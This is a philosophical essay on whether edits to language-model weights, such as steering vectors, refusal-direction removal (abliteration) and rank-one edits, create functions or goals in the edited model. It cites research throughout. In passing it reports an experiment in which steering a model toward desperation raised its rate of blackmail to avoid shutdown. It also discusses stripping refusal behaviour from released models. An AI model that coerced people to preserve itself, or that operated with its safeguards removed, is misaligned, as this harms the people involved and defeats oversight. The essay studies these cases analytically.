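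Training shaped both copies, but no training step ever scored a reply from the steered model. In the example, its first weight is 1.7, well outside the range between the two copies. The steered model is like a child who inherits a new combination of genes. Selection may have favoured each gene for something, but it has not yet acted on the combination.

### Training the vector itself

An edit contains the most selection when an optimiser adjusts the vector directly. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four language models and added one trainable vector at the end of every layer. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer to a maths problem. On school-level problems, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score it reached when reinforcement learning could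 change all its weights. The other three models scored between five and seven points lower with trained vectors than with full training.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the skills were already in the models and that the rewards only strengthened them. Their argument assumes that a vector can amplify features but not create them, so the scores alone don't establish their conclusion. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the required format, since one model's score started below 1%.

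A follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, shows where selection enters. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and training made each answer more or less likely according to

a = r − b

where r is the answer's reward and b is the average reward of all 16. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four answers are correct, b is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are correct, they all get 0 and nothing changes. An answer gains only by doing better than its rivals.

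The rewards sometimes selected for a very simple effect. In one Qwen model, the last layer's vector mainly made replies begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to each prompt gave the unedited model about three quarters of that vector's improvement. On a selected-effects account, the vector's function is still to produce correct answers, because correct answers earned the rewards, and it does this by making replies start with "To".

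### Where a function begins

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives the most useful test for the middle of the scale. A trait's function is the activity that helped it to be copied or kept over others in a population. When two nerve connections compete for the same target, the brain may keep the more active one and eliminate the other. The surviving connection has the function of doing whatever got it kept, even though it was never copied. By the same reasoning, a vector that an engineer kept because it outperformed other candidates would have a function after that one choice. Garson offers the theory for biological traits rather than artefacts, so applying it to a vector extends it.

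A single choice among variants counts as selection only if a variant's effect explains why it was chosen, and when there are many variants, luck can explain the choice instead. Suppose 5,000 variants are equally good and each answers two thirds of all questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, the luckiest would probably score about 78%, but it would score about 67% on new ones. Biologists call it drift when a trait spreads by luck, and drift doesn't create functions.

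Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They reproduced Gan and Isola's gains without changing any weights, by adding fixed random biases to the model's scores for possible next words, choosing the biases that did best and combining the resulting versions' answers by vote. They also tried repeated sampling and voting without selection. The figures below are for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle.

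| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Unedited model, one answer | 66.6% |
| Vote among selected random weight changes | 91.7% |
| Vote among selected random biases | 90.7% |
| Vote among ordinary samples, without selection | 92.1% |

For this model, choosing the variants contributed little, so it would be a stretch to say that each one has the function of solving puzzles. Selection mattered more in weaker models, where it filtered out unreliable variants. But it could favour a high score over skill at chemistry. In one comparison on chemical reactions, the selected biases scored 42.7% and the selected weight changes 39.4%. The biases scored higher because they predicted the most common type of reaction more often. When every type counted equally, they did worse, at 26.7% against 29.7%.

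Testing the winner again on new questions would help to separate an effect from luck. But repetition doesn't seem necessary for a function, just as a nerve connection doesn't have to win twice to have one. One choice explains why a particular vector is in the model, while many rounds of variation and choice can also explain why the vector has the numbers it has.

Garson's requirement of a population causes more trouble. He needs it to exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but nobody thinks their hardness has the function of resisting the waves. Members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving, and scattered rocks don't. Critics replied that rocks in a rockfall or a tumbler do, because they grind one another down, and in a later paper Garson accepts that his definition needs a substantial revision. Candidate vectors meet the original requirement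 if the engineer ranks them and keeps the best, because whether each one is kept depends on the others' scores. They don't meet it if the engineer keeps every vector that reaches a pass mark, because then no vector affects another's chances. It would be odd if this detail of the procedure decided whether a vector has a function.

The requirement also raises doubt about whether training can create functions. By Hebb's rule, nerve cells that are often active together strengthen their connection. Garson holds that this can't create a new function by itself, because the connections don't compete with each other. Gradient descent likewise improves one vector, by repeatedly adjusting its numbers in the direction that reduces error, instead of choosing among several. One possible reply is that the answers compete. Their probabilities add up to 1, so training can make one answer more likely only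 by making others less likely. This resembles trial-and-error learning, which Garson accepts as a source of functions.

If that reply works, his account gives these verdicts:

| Edit | What selection acted on | Does the edit have its own function? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, first try | the host | no |
| Average of activations, first try | the host | no |
| Best of several candidates | the finished edit, once | yes, if its effect explains the choice |
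| Difference between two fine-tunes | the two trained copies | no, unless the editor also chose among versions |
| Vector trained with rewards | the vector's effects, many times | yes |

The verdicts don't follow the order of the scale, because selecting an edit's ingredients is different from selecting the result. Contrastive weight steering uses a lot of training, but there is a stronger case for assigning a function to a random change that was chosen over alternatives in a fair comparison. If an editor tries several values of α and keeps the best one, the result of steering has been selected too.

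A stricter theorist would reject most of this. In *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, Roloff (2023) argues against Garson's extension and defends Millikan's requirement that only things that are in some sense reproductions can have functions. A vector picked once is not a copy of an earlier one, so it would not meet this requirement. But Millikan also allows derived functions. A new thing has a derived function when something with its own function produces it, in the right way, as a means of fulfilling that function. Roloff discusses derived functions in connection with new traits that selection never favoured in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. If the editor's desire to raise sales has a function, the vector made to satisfy it may have a derived one. Its place on the scale would then hardly matter, because an untested average would qualify just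 as a trained vector would.

None of this is enough for a goal in Butlin's sense, because one choice is very little learning history, even if the engineer compares total sales over whole conversations.

### Two routes to one vector

Suppose two engineers have identical copies of the shop adviser. One freezes the weights and trains a single vector, using rewards for sales over whole conversations, and ends up with (1.2, 1.6). The other averages some activations, takes the first result and happens to get the same vector. Both store it in the same bias, so their files are identical.

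On a selected-effects account, the vector has the function of raising sales in one file but not in the other. On Butlin's account, only the trained model has the goal of raising sales. If someone mixed up the files, no test could show which was which. A defender of these accounts can reply that a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. That may be right, and the difference could matter to someone asking why the model pushes expensive products, but it doesn't help predict what either model will do.

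A real trained vector could in principle match a calculated one, because both have the same form. *Why Steering Works* describes fine-tuning and steering as versions of one kind of weight update. Image generators provide the closest real comparison. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* trained some vectors directly with rewards and fitted others to imitate reward-trained models. The figures are shares of the improvement that reinforcement learning achieved by changing weights.

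| Task | Fitted vectors, no reward | Vectors trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing requested text | 94.4% | 104.6% |
| Making images people prefer | 90.8% | 103.6% |

Images made with either kind of vector beat the original model's in about 60% to 65% of people's pairwise comparisons and roughly tied with the reward-trained model's. The fitted vectors are like Butlin's supervised mimic because they were fitted without a reward, yet they had nearly the same effect.

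Simple averages were less similar. For images people prefer, the average pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short, and lengthening it raised its share of the improvement from 61% to 79%. For drawing text, the average pointed in the wrong direction, and the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to it produced 96% of their gain.

Language models show an even larger gap. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B on the inputs and outputs of a function that had only a made-up codename. The model could then describe the function in words, although the training data never did. The fine-tuning had mostly added a single constant vector, and training a vector directly also worked. The obvious way to calculate a vector without training it is to take the model's average activations for the real concept,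 say "divide_by_four", and subtract those for the codename. In early layers this vector also did well on the tests, but it pointed in a very different direction from the trained one.

Training again with a different random seed also gave a vector that was not much like the first. Since two vectors trained in the same way can differ, a large difference from the calculated vector is not evidence of a special kind of history. However, when Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at right angles to a successful one in a maths model, none did as well. For now, real pairs are more alike in their behaviour than in their weights, and they may behave differently on untested inputs.

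Sinii and colleagues also moved trained vectors between related models, which separates a vector's history from its host's. Vectors from the base version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. But vectors from the maths version of the 7B model made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse. A moved vector could keep its function, as a transplanted heart does, even in a host it makes worse.

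### Reading history from the weights

Rank-one edits can leave clear traces. Youssef and colleagues found that the edit was concentrated in the largest rank-one piece of the matrix in GPT-2 XL but spread over several pieces in Llama 3. They could tell edited matrices from unedited ones, and they also trained a method to recover the inserted answer. They put edited matrices into a model one at a time, gave it five meaningless tokens as input and trained the other weights in that layer until the model produced the answer. After training on 600 edits, the method was right at least 85% of the time for kinds of facts not included in the training.

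These traces show that someone has strengthened a particular answer, but not whether there was any selection. An optimiser can also train a rank-one change, and the engineer may have tried one candidate or a thousand. A vector in a bias leaves fewer traces, since a bias is just a list of numbers. It stands out only if that kind of model normally has no bias there.

Someone with the original weights can subtract them from the edited weights and study the change. Fierro and Roger compared the changes made by fine-tuning with an "evil" direction in weight space, and found preliminary evidence that the similarity can reveal misalignment. This comparison helps show what a change does, but not why it is there. To find out about selection, an investigator needs the training logs and the scores of the rejected candidates. The need for outside evidence doesn't count against the theory, since a biologist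 can't work out the function of a zebra's stripes from the stripes alone either. But a company can delete its logs, and then two models with different functions may be impossible to tell apart.

### Selection after release

An edit made without selection can come under selection later, when people copy the edited file because it never refuses. Under Garson's definition, the original file also has the function of complying once copying has begun, because its compliance helped make people copy it rather than other files. This avoids the odd result that only the copies have that function.

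Popularity alone doesn't establish such a function. People also download a model because it is small, fast or at the top of a list, and its compliance may then be a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood. Comparing model files that differ only in how often they refuse would give better evidence. If the more compliant ones spread faster and replaced the others on people's computers, compliance would explain their success.

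Even then, selection would explain less about a single model than about the collection. Garson doubts that natural selection explains why a particular zebra has stripes, though it does explain why stripes are common among zebras. Likewise, users' choices might explain why compliant models are common, while the edit explains why a particular model complies.

A released model could also have conflicting functions. Garson accepts such conflicts, and suggests that the brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and a learned one of pursuing cocaine. Similarly, a popular model with its refusal direction removed might have a function of refusing harmful requests because of its training, and one of answering them because users chose it for that. Answering a harmful request would then fulfill the function it got from users' choices but not the one it got from training.

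## Judging the edit by present structure

On a structural account, two copies of the shop adviser with identical weights have the same goals, even if one was trained with rewards for sales and the other was made by averaging weights. An investigator can therefore reach a verdict without the training logs. The copies have to be compared under the same instructions and with the same tools, because changing either can make the same weights behave very differently. But philosophers disagree about which present facts give a system a goal.

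### Conditions for a goal

Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett both defended *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if they make its behaviour, including anything it says, rational. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. So the edited adviser has a desire for customers to spend only if that desire explains its replies better than a fixed push that someone has added.

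*Dispositionalism* treats a desire as a set of dispositions. In Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire an outcome when they are inclined to do what would usually produce it if their beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes, so an adviser that recommends a sold-out product may still want a sale if it believes the product is in stock. But the condition also makes desires harder to identify, because a different desire combined with a different belief could produce the same recommendation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain.

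Some dispositionalists think desire also requires conscious feelings. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true involves a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems true. If AI models can't feel anything, then on this theory neither trained nor edited models have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt the theory, because someone could act out of duty without feeling any pleasure.

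According to *representationalism*, a system has a goal only if it has an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. If nothing inside the edited adviser stood for the customer's spending, a representationalist could deny that it had the goal, even if it sold warranties.

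*Cybernetic* accounts of goals, such as Ernest Nagel's, don't require beliefs or desires. On these accounts, a system has a goal if it tends toward an outcome and compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, suggests that thermostats and house plants are arguably goal-directed in some such sense, though this doesn't make them purposeful agents. It is difficult for these accounts to exclude a marble in a bowl, which also returns to the bottom after a push. Tugby thinks that reductive accounts of this kind face serious problems, but a tester can apply them directly by disturbing the system and watching what it does.

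### How Davidson could deny Swampman thoughts

Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts, even though Swampman behaves exactly as Davidson did and an interpretationist might be expected to attribute the same thoughts to both. His reason depends on what an interpreter would know. He held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. Someone interpreting a stranger's language from scratch has to notice which things in the world prompt which words. A fully informed interpreter of Swampman would find that no house has ever prompted him to say "house".

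Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report a distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, and supplemented interpretationism, on which certain background conditions must also hold. Davidson's verdict makes sense if one of those conditions is a history of dealings with the things one talks about. His account would then depend on more than present structure, so he could consistently give different verdicts on two physically identical creatures.

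Unlike Swampman, an edited model has a training history, and adding a sales vector preserves nearly all of whatever connection training gave the host's words to the world. Davidson's condition also concerns how words and thoughts get their meaning, and doesn't require a separate history for each desire. On his view, the shop adviser could therefore have an inserted desire that Butlin's account excludes. The same verdict would apply to the trained file and the computed file, because both come from the same host.

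### Language agents and quasi-goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan but store their observations, goals and plans as text. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town where each agent begins with a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. One agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then used their answers in its plans.

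An interpretationist can say that little besides the party would connect all these conversations, and a dispositionalist can say that such acts would tend to bring about a successful party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the desire with a sentence in the agent's memory, which a representationalist can cite as the relevant representation. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable dispositionalist theories that don't require feelings.

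Suppose the shop runs its adviser as a language agent whose memory contains the goal that customers leave satisfied, and an editor then adds a sales vector to the model's weights. The edit wouldn't change the goal written in memory. A representationalist could say that the agent still has that goal and that the edited model now serves it badly. A dispositionalist would go by what the whole agent does, and would say that if it regularly sacrifices satisfaction for sales, the sentence in its memory no longer describes its goal.

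Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, gives two conditions for agency and treats them as essentially equivalent. An AI system counts as an agent to the degree that

1. talk of its beliefs, goals and other mental states is useful, and
2. it pursues coherent goals and reliably adjusts what it does to reach them in many kinds of environment.

A system can meet one condition without the other. For example, it is useful to say that a chess program wants to win, although the program can't do anything away from the board. Language models have trouble meeting the second, more demanding condition because, as Ward notes, they may adapt to irrelevant details of a prompt. A steering vector that made the adviser favour the expensive product in most conversations but the cheap one in others would make this worse. By Ward's standard, the edit could leave the adviser less of an agent than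 before.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a way to set aside the dispute over whether models really have mental states. He argues that the models we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a *quasi-desire* if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as having the desire, whether or not it has a real one. Interpretationists offer this condition as a theory of desire, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. A *quasi-goal* is the same idea applied to goals.

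The term is useful but commits its user to very little. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-desires are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the flat. Congdon adds that asking a model to play a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, which makes them poor descriptions of a psychology. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

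Congdon's villain may be less of a problem for Chalmers than it seems, because Chalmers thinks we talk to something tied to a particular conversation, so its quasi-desires could change from one conversation to the next. A vector folded into the weights acts in every conversation, so the tendency it produces is steadier in that respect than a role set by a prompt. The edited adviser therefore plausibly has a quasi-goal of selling the expensive product. But attributing that quasi-goal to it only restates what testers already see, and doesn't help them predict whether the adviser will try something else when the product is out of stock.

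### Being optimised and looking optimised

In the 2025 forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski leaves open the choice between historical and structural optimisation. The drawback of the structural option is that gas particles spelling "1+1=2" would mean something, just as Swampman's thoughts would.

Demski doubts that we can avoid this problem by pointing out that gas is almost always random, so anyone who expected messages in it would predict badly. Demski's reason is that we need to be able to judge things one at a time, and assuming a purpose gives very good predictions for that patch of gas at that moment. Demski isn't certain, and allows that we may have to consider an object in its context. Weight edits raise the same issue. If an engineer adds random noise to a thousand copies of a model, one of them may turn out better at a puzzle, and on its own it could look designed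 for puzzles.

A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that the structural reading gives up teleosemantics, the theory that mental states get their content from what they are for. On the usual version, a thought's content comes from its history of optimisation. Someone who says only that it is useful to treat Swampman's thoughts as if they had such a history is no longer talking about teleosemantics. Demski accepts that this is probably right about how philosophers have used the word, but thinks the insight worth keeping survives. The objection seems correct, and it matters for more than terminology, because the theory used history to define what counts as an error, and a structural account needs another way to define it.

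Diacoumis prefers to look for a producer and a consumer. In a frog, the visual system produces a state when a fly passes, and the motor system consumes it by snapping the tongue. Swampman has such mechanisms, although no process optimised them. The drifting particles have neither a producer nor a consumer, so Diacoumis can deny them meaning without appealing to history.

This proposal treats two of the edits differently. In a rank-one edit, the row responds to a particular internal input and later layers use the result, so the new association has something like a producer and a consumer. A vector in a bias has consumers but no producer. It stays the same whatever the customer says, so it can't carry information to the rest of the model. It might still work as a constant instruction, if later layers use it to choose between ways of getting a sale.

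Ramana, Steve and John, in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, discuss a more exact test for looking optimised. Data look optimised if the shortest program that generates them has the form

x = argmax objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

The program picks whichever option scores highest on some objective. Suppose a pile of driftwood fits together into a nearly perfect sphere. "Choose pieces that leave the least empty space" is a much shorter description than a list of every piece and its shape. Steve objects that the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe might give an even shorter description of anything. The test therefore has to be whether a description helps an observer who doesn't know all that, so the answer depends partly on the observer.

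### When a push amounts to a goal

A thermostat shows how adding a fixed number can have different results. Suppose it turns the furnace on whenever its reading is below a target of 20 degrees. If someone leaves a small electric heater running in the room, the furnace runs less and the room stays at 20. The extra heat is a disturbance, and the thermostat corrects for it. If someone turns the dial up by two degrees, the room settles at 22, because the thermostat has a new goal.

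The room also settles at 22 if the sensor starts reading two degrees too low, but now the goal is still 20 and the information is wrong. If T is the temperature, e the sensor's error and g the target, the furnace turns on when

T + e < g, which is the same as T < g − e

Only the difference between g and e affects the room, so raising the target by 2 and lowering the reading by 2 have the same effect. Someone who watches only the room can't tell which has happened. A display that shows the reading would reveal the faulty sensor, because it would show 20 in a room at 22. An interpretationist needs further behaviour, such as this display, to tell the cases apart, whereas a representationalist can open the thermostat to see which value changed.

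Whether a folded-in vector works like the electric heater, the dial or the faulty sensor depends on how the rest of the model uses it, which we can't tell from its formula. In the simplest case, the vector just makes certain replies more likely. Suppose the adviser always gives the reply with the highest score, and the vector adds 2 to the score of any reply that recommends the expensive product.

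| Situation and reply | Score before the edit | Score with the push | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| In stock: expensive product | 4 | 6 | $100 |
| In stock: cheap product | 5 | 5 | $40 |
| In stock: cheap product with warranty | 3 | 3 | $55 |
| Out of stock: expensive product | 1 | 3 | $0 |
| Out of stock: cheap product | 5 | 5 | $40 |
| Out of stock: cheap product with warranty | 3 | 3 | $55 |

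When the expensive product is in stock, the pushed adviser and an adviser that aims to maximise spending both recommend it. When it is out of stock, the pushed adviser goes back to the cheap product, while the adviser that aims to maximise spending sells the warranty. A push of 5 would make the pushed adviser recommend the out-of-stock product, with a score of 6. No push of this kind would make it sell the warranty, because the push favours one sort of reply regardless of what that reply would achieve. To have a goal, an adviser must choose replies that serve it and change them when the situation changes.

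By the compression test, too, this adviser has no goal of raising spending. "Add 2 to any reply that recommends the expensive product" is a short description of the edit, and with the original scores it predicts every choice in the table. "Choose whatever makes the customer spend most" predicts the wrong choice in the second situation. The test would favor the spending goal if the adviser also sold accessories and arranged repeat visits, because each new behavior would add another push to the description of the edit but nothing to the sentence about spending.

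A real vector may have a more complicated effect, since later layers combine it with everything else in the model. It might put the host into the state it enters when prompted to play a salesperson on commission. The host already contains much information about how salespeople work, so it could supply the warranties and accessories itself. On a structural account, that vector would be more like the thermostat's dial, and the edited model would have a new goal even though the editor had stored only a constant.

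A model can have a goal and also a pull toward something else. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked it, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key.

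An agent that fetches a key to open a door is using the key as a means to an end. A constant push toward keys would also send it to a key that opens nothing. Similarly, an edited adviser could be good at satisfying customers and still tend to recommend the expensive product when this helps nobody.

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model, because behaviour alone can mislead. A system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or it may behave well because that serves some other goal. They decoded a rough map of the agent's and the goal's positions from the model's activations, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what they decoded. For the shop adviser, similar evidence would be a decodable estimate of how much the customer will spend, and signs that this estimate affects the model's choice of reply.

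Cybernetic accounts suggest disturbing the model and seeing what it returns to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, in effect did this, using steering as the disturbance. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering their activations toward an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it toward body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying, but then, with the steering still on, it broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to optics.

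In a reply like this, the push is the disturbance and answering the question is the goal. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in only 3.8% of its replies, and the four smaller models in less than 1%. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised its rate to 14.8%. The push also seems to have weakened the model's ability to correct itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave it an off-topic beginning without any push, it restarted more often and nearly always succeeded, but only about half of its restarts succeeded under the push. The model might correct itself even less often under a permanent sales vector, because talk of expensive products rarely looks off-topic in a shop.

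A vector might instead affect how well the model pursues any goal. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current strategy is likely to succeed. Pushing the activations toward the high end suppressed self-correction. Building that vector into the weights could produce a model that persists with bad plans, but it would be odd to say the model had acquired a goal of doing so. The same direction might also help to identify goals. If activation along it falls when a customer decides not to buy, the adviser is probably trying to make the sale.

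Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, argue that steering can change what a model does without changing what it pursues. They cite an experiment in which steering a model toward desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and hold that this changed neither its goals nor its understanding of the situation. That is plausible, since people also do things in desperation that they otherwise wouldn't. But a dispositionalist could reply that a model much more willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down now has a stronger desire to keep running. Both explanations predict the higher blackmail rate, so one would have to test whether the steered model also protects itself in ways that take patience, which a stronger desire would explain better than desperation would.

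### Verdicts on the three edits

The table applies these philosophers' conditions to weight edits, which none of them discussed. It assumes that the edits behave as the existing tests suggest.

| Account | Refusal direction removed | Kind lies now approved | Sales vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | no new goal; the host's wish to help explains its compliance | no new value; the answers are too inconsistent | no new goal if a fixed push explains the replies as well |
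| Dispositionalism | weaker desire to avoid harm | no general desire or belief, only a narrow habit | a desire only if the model finds other ways to sell |
| Representationalism | depends on whether recognition of harm still guides action | a new local association, often with the old one still present | a goal only if something stands for spending and guides replies |
| Cybernetic accounts | old goal remains if the model avoids harm in other ways | no new goal, since there is no outcome to return to | no new goal if nothing makes up for lost sales |

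In the removal case, the accounts agree that there is no new goal of complying with every request. A model with that goal would do more than answer. For example, it might ask for missing details or look for another route when someone blocked its tools. The edited model might well do both, but the unedited model already does these things for harmless requests, so its existing tendency to help is enough to explain them.

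The accounts differ more over what has happened to the old goal. Suppose the edited model still recognises that a request is harmful and answers anyway. A dispositionalist would say that the model's desire to avoid harm has weakened or gone, because the model is no longer disposed to act on it. A representationalist can add that the representation of harm has survived but no longer leads to a refusal. If the model still added warnings or suggested a safer alternative, a cybernetic account would imply that it still aimed to avoid harm and had lost one means of doing so.

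### Malfunction without a past

Structural accounts have more trouble with malfunction. In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is the role it plays in producing what a larger system can do. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. These role functions don't depend on a part's history, and they suit engineers, who want to know what each part of a model contributes.

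But a role function is what a part does, and a broken part doesn't do it. Before the removal edit, the matrix W helped the model to refuse. The edited matrix W′ doesn't, so on this account refusing is no longer part of its role and it isn't failing at anything. By the same reasoning, a stopped heart isn't malfunctioning. Tugby requires any theory of function to distinguish a malfunctioning part from one that never had the function, and the simplest version of Cummins's theory doesn't. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, add that this version also counts too many effects as functions, since nerve cells produce heat as well as signals.

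Brandon Conley proposed a repair in 2023. He argued that a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. On this view, a stopped heart is faulty because other hearts pump, and W′ is faulty because the corresponding matrix in other copies of the model helps to produce refusals.

The verdict then depends on which models we compare. The edited model is defective compared with the released chat model, but normal compared with the version from before fine-tuning, which never learned to refuse. If edited copies became far more common than unedited ones, the copies that still refused might be the defective ones. For hearts, the right comparison is fairly obvious because animals belong to species. Model files don't come sorted in this way, and the natural way to sort them is by ancestry, which makes the verdict depend on history again.

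On organisational accounts, functions belong to parts of systems that maintain themselves. The heart supplies the body with blood, and the body keeps the heart alive. Matteo Mossio and colleagues hold that a part's function is its contribution to an organisation of this kind, and that a part malfunctions when it fails to contribute properly. A chat model doesn't appear to qualify, because its matrices help produce replies but the replies don't keep the matrices in existence. On this account, refusing was never a function of the model considered alone, so removing it can't cause a malfunction.

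A company and its model together come closer to maintaining themselves. The model's replies earn money that pays for the computers, and its refusals may help the company avoid lawsuits. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) also look beyond the model, and argue that people and language models together can produce something closer to intentional agency than earlier tools could. Within the company, a model that stopped refusing would be malfunctioning. But a hobbyist may keep the same edited file because it never refuses, and for the hobbyist, a refusal would be the malfunction. A structural account can allow both verdicts because the settings differ, but it doesn't settle whether the edit itself damaged the model.

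Dong and Piccinini favour a goal-contribution account, on which a part's function is its regular contribution to a goal of the organism. They count survival, development, reproduction and helping others as biological goals. A part malfunctions when it fails to contribute at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Slow digestion during hard exercise is therefore not a malfunction, because the muscles need the blood. Since the contribution must be regular, a lucky accident doesn't give a part a function. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, saving people from bombs doesn't become a function of headaches.

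This account handles new traits better than selected-effects theories do. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, digesting it is a function from the start. Similarly, an edit that corrects an outdated fact could have a function immediately if giving correct answers is one of the model's goals.

In the removal case, testers can also look for signs that the model still tries to prevent harm after the edit, such as warning people or leaving out the most dangerous step. If it does, the refusal mechanism is malfunctioning by the standard of a goal the model still has, because its refusals used to serve that goal and no longer do. If there is no sign of the goal, the account gives no standard by which the mechanism is malfunctioning. This is the most useful of the ahistorical replies because its verdict depends on present behaviour that someone can check.

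On this view, however, an editor can make a fault disappear by doing more damage. Removing the refusals and leaving the goal intact produces a malfunction, but also removing every other trace of concern about harm produces a model with nothing wrong with it. Biology avoids this problem because even a dying animal belongs to a population whose members have to survive and reproduce, which keeps the standard in place. A language model has no such fixed goals. Calling the second model broken would require a standard from outside its present structure, either from its training or from what its makers intended.

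## Telling a malfunction from a changed goal

When an edited model starts behaving differently, the edit may have released a tendency the model already had, changed its goal, damaged a part, or repaired a fault. A single measurement, such as a rise in the number of requests the model answers, can be consistent with all four.

| Description | What the edit did | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
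| Released tendency | removed something that held the tendency back | other ways of lifting the restraint bring out the same tendency, or an earlier version of the model shows it |
| Changed goal | directed the model at a new outcome | the model finds other means when the usual one fails, and gives up other things for the outcome |
| Damaged part | stopped a part from doing what it is supposed to do | the model gets worse at something it is supposed to do |
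| Repaired fault | made a part do what it had failed to do | the model gets better at something it is supposed to do, without losing much else |

Calling a change damage or repair, like calling it a malfunction, assumes that the thing changed has a function. More than one description can also be true of the same change. For example, cutting a dog's lead damages the lead and releases the dog.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides good evidence that an edit can release an ability the model already has. It tested whether models notice when researchers plant a concept in their activations. Gemma 3 27B noticed 10.8% of the time, and 63.8% of the time after the researchers removed its refusal direction. They suspected that refusal training had taught the model to deny having internal states, so they also fine-tuned it to prefer answers that affirmed such states, and detection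 again rose substantially. Since two different interventions brought out the ability, probably neither created it. Part of the rise may just be a greater willingness to say yes, because false alarms also increased when the refusal direction was removed.

The researchers then compared snapshots of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of training. The ability emerged during preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers, not during pretraining. A tester who compared an edited model only with its pretrained version could therefore think that the edit had created an ability it had only released.

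### A study of 21,600 stock calls

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for effects of abliteration in a task unrelated to refusing. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read briefs from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would go up or down. It also chose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote a "confession", a sentence arguing against its own decision. Fafuła chose weekly share prices because their movements are close to random. No model could do well through skill, so a consistent difference between two models would show a difference in inclination.

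The study covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026. It used Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated copy of each. Each model made every call five times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 across the four. The two unedited models made all 10,800 of their calls without refusing.

Both abliterated copies came from the same publisher, huihui-ai. Fafuła ran all four models with the same software and prompt, and checked that the text reaching them was identical. The check showed that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. In an earlier pilot, which compared copies compressed with different tools, abliteration had seemed to remove doubt. With clean copies, the edited Gemma stated slightly more doubt than the original.

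| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of up calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | predicted in advance |
| Mean stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | exploratory |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | exploratory |
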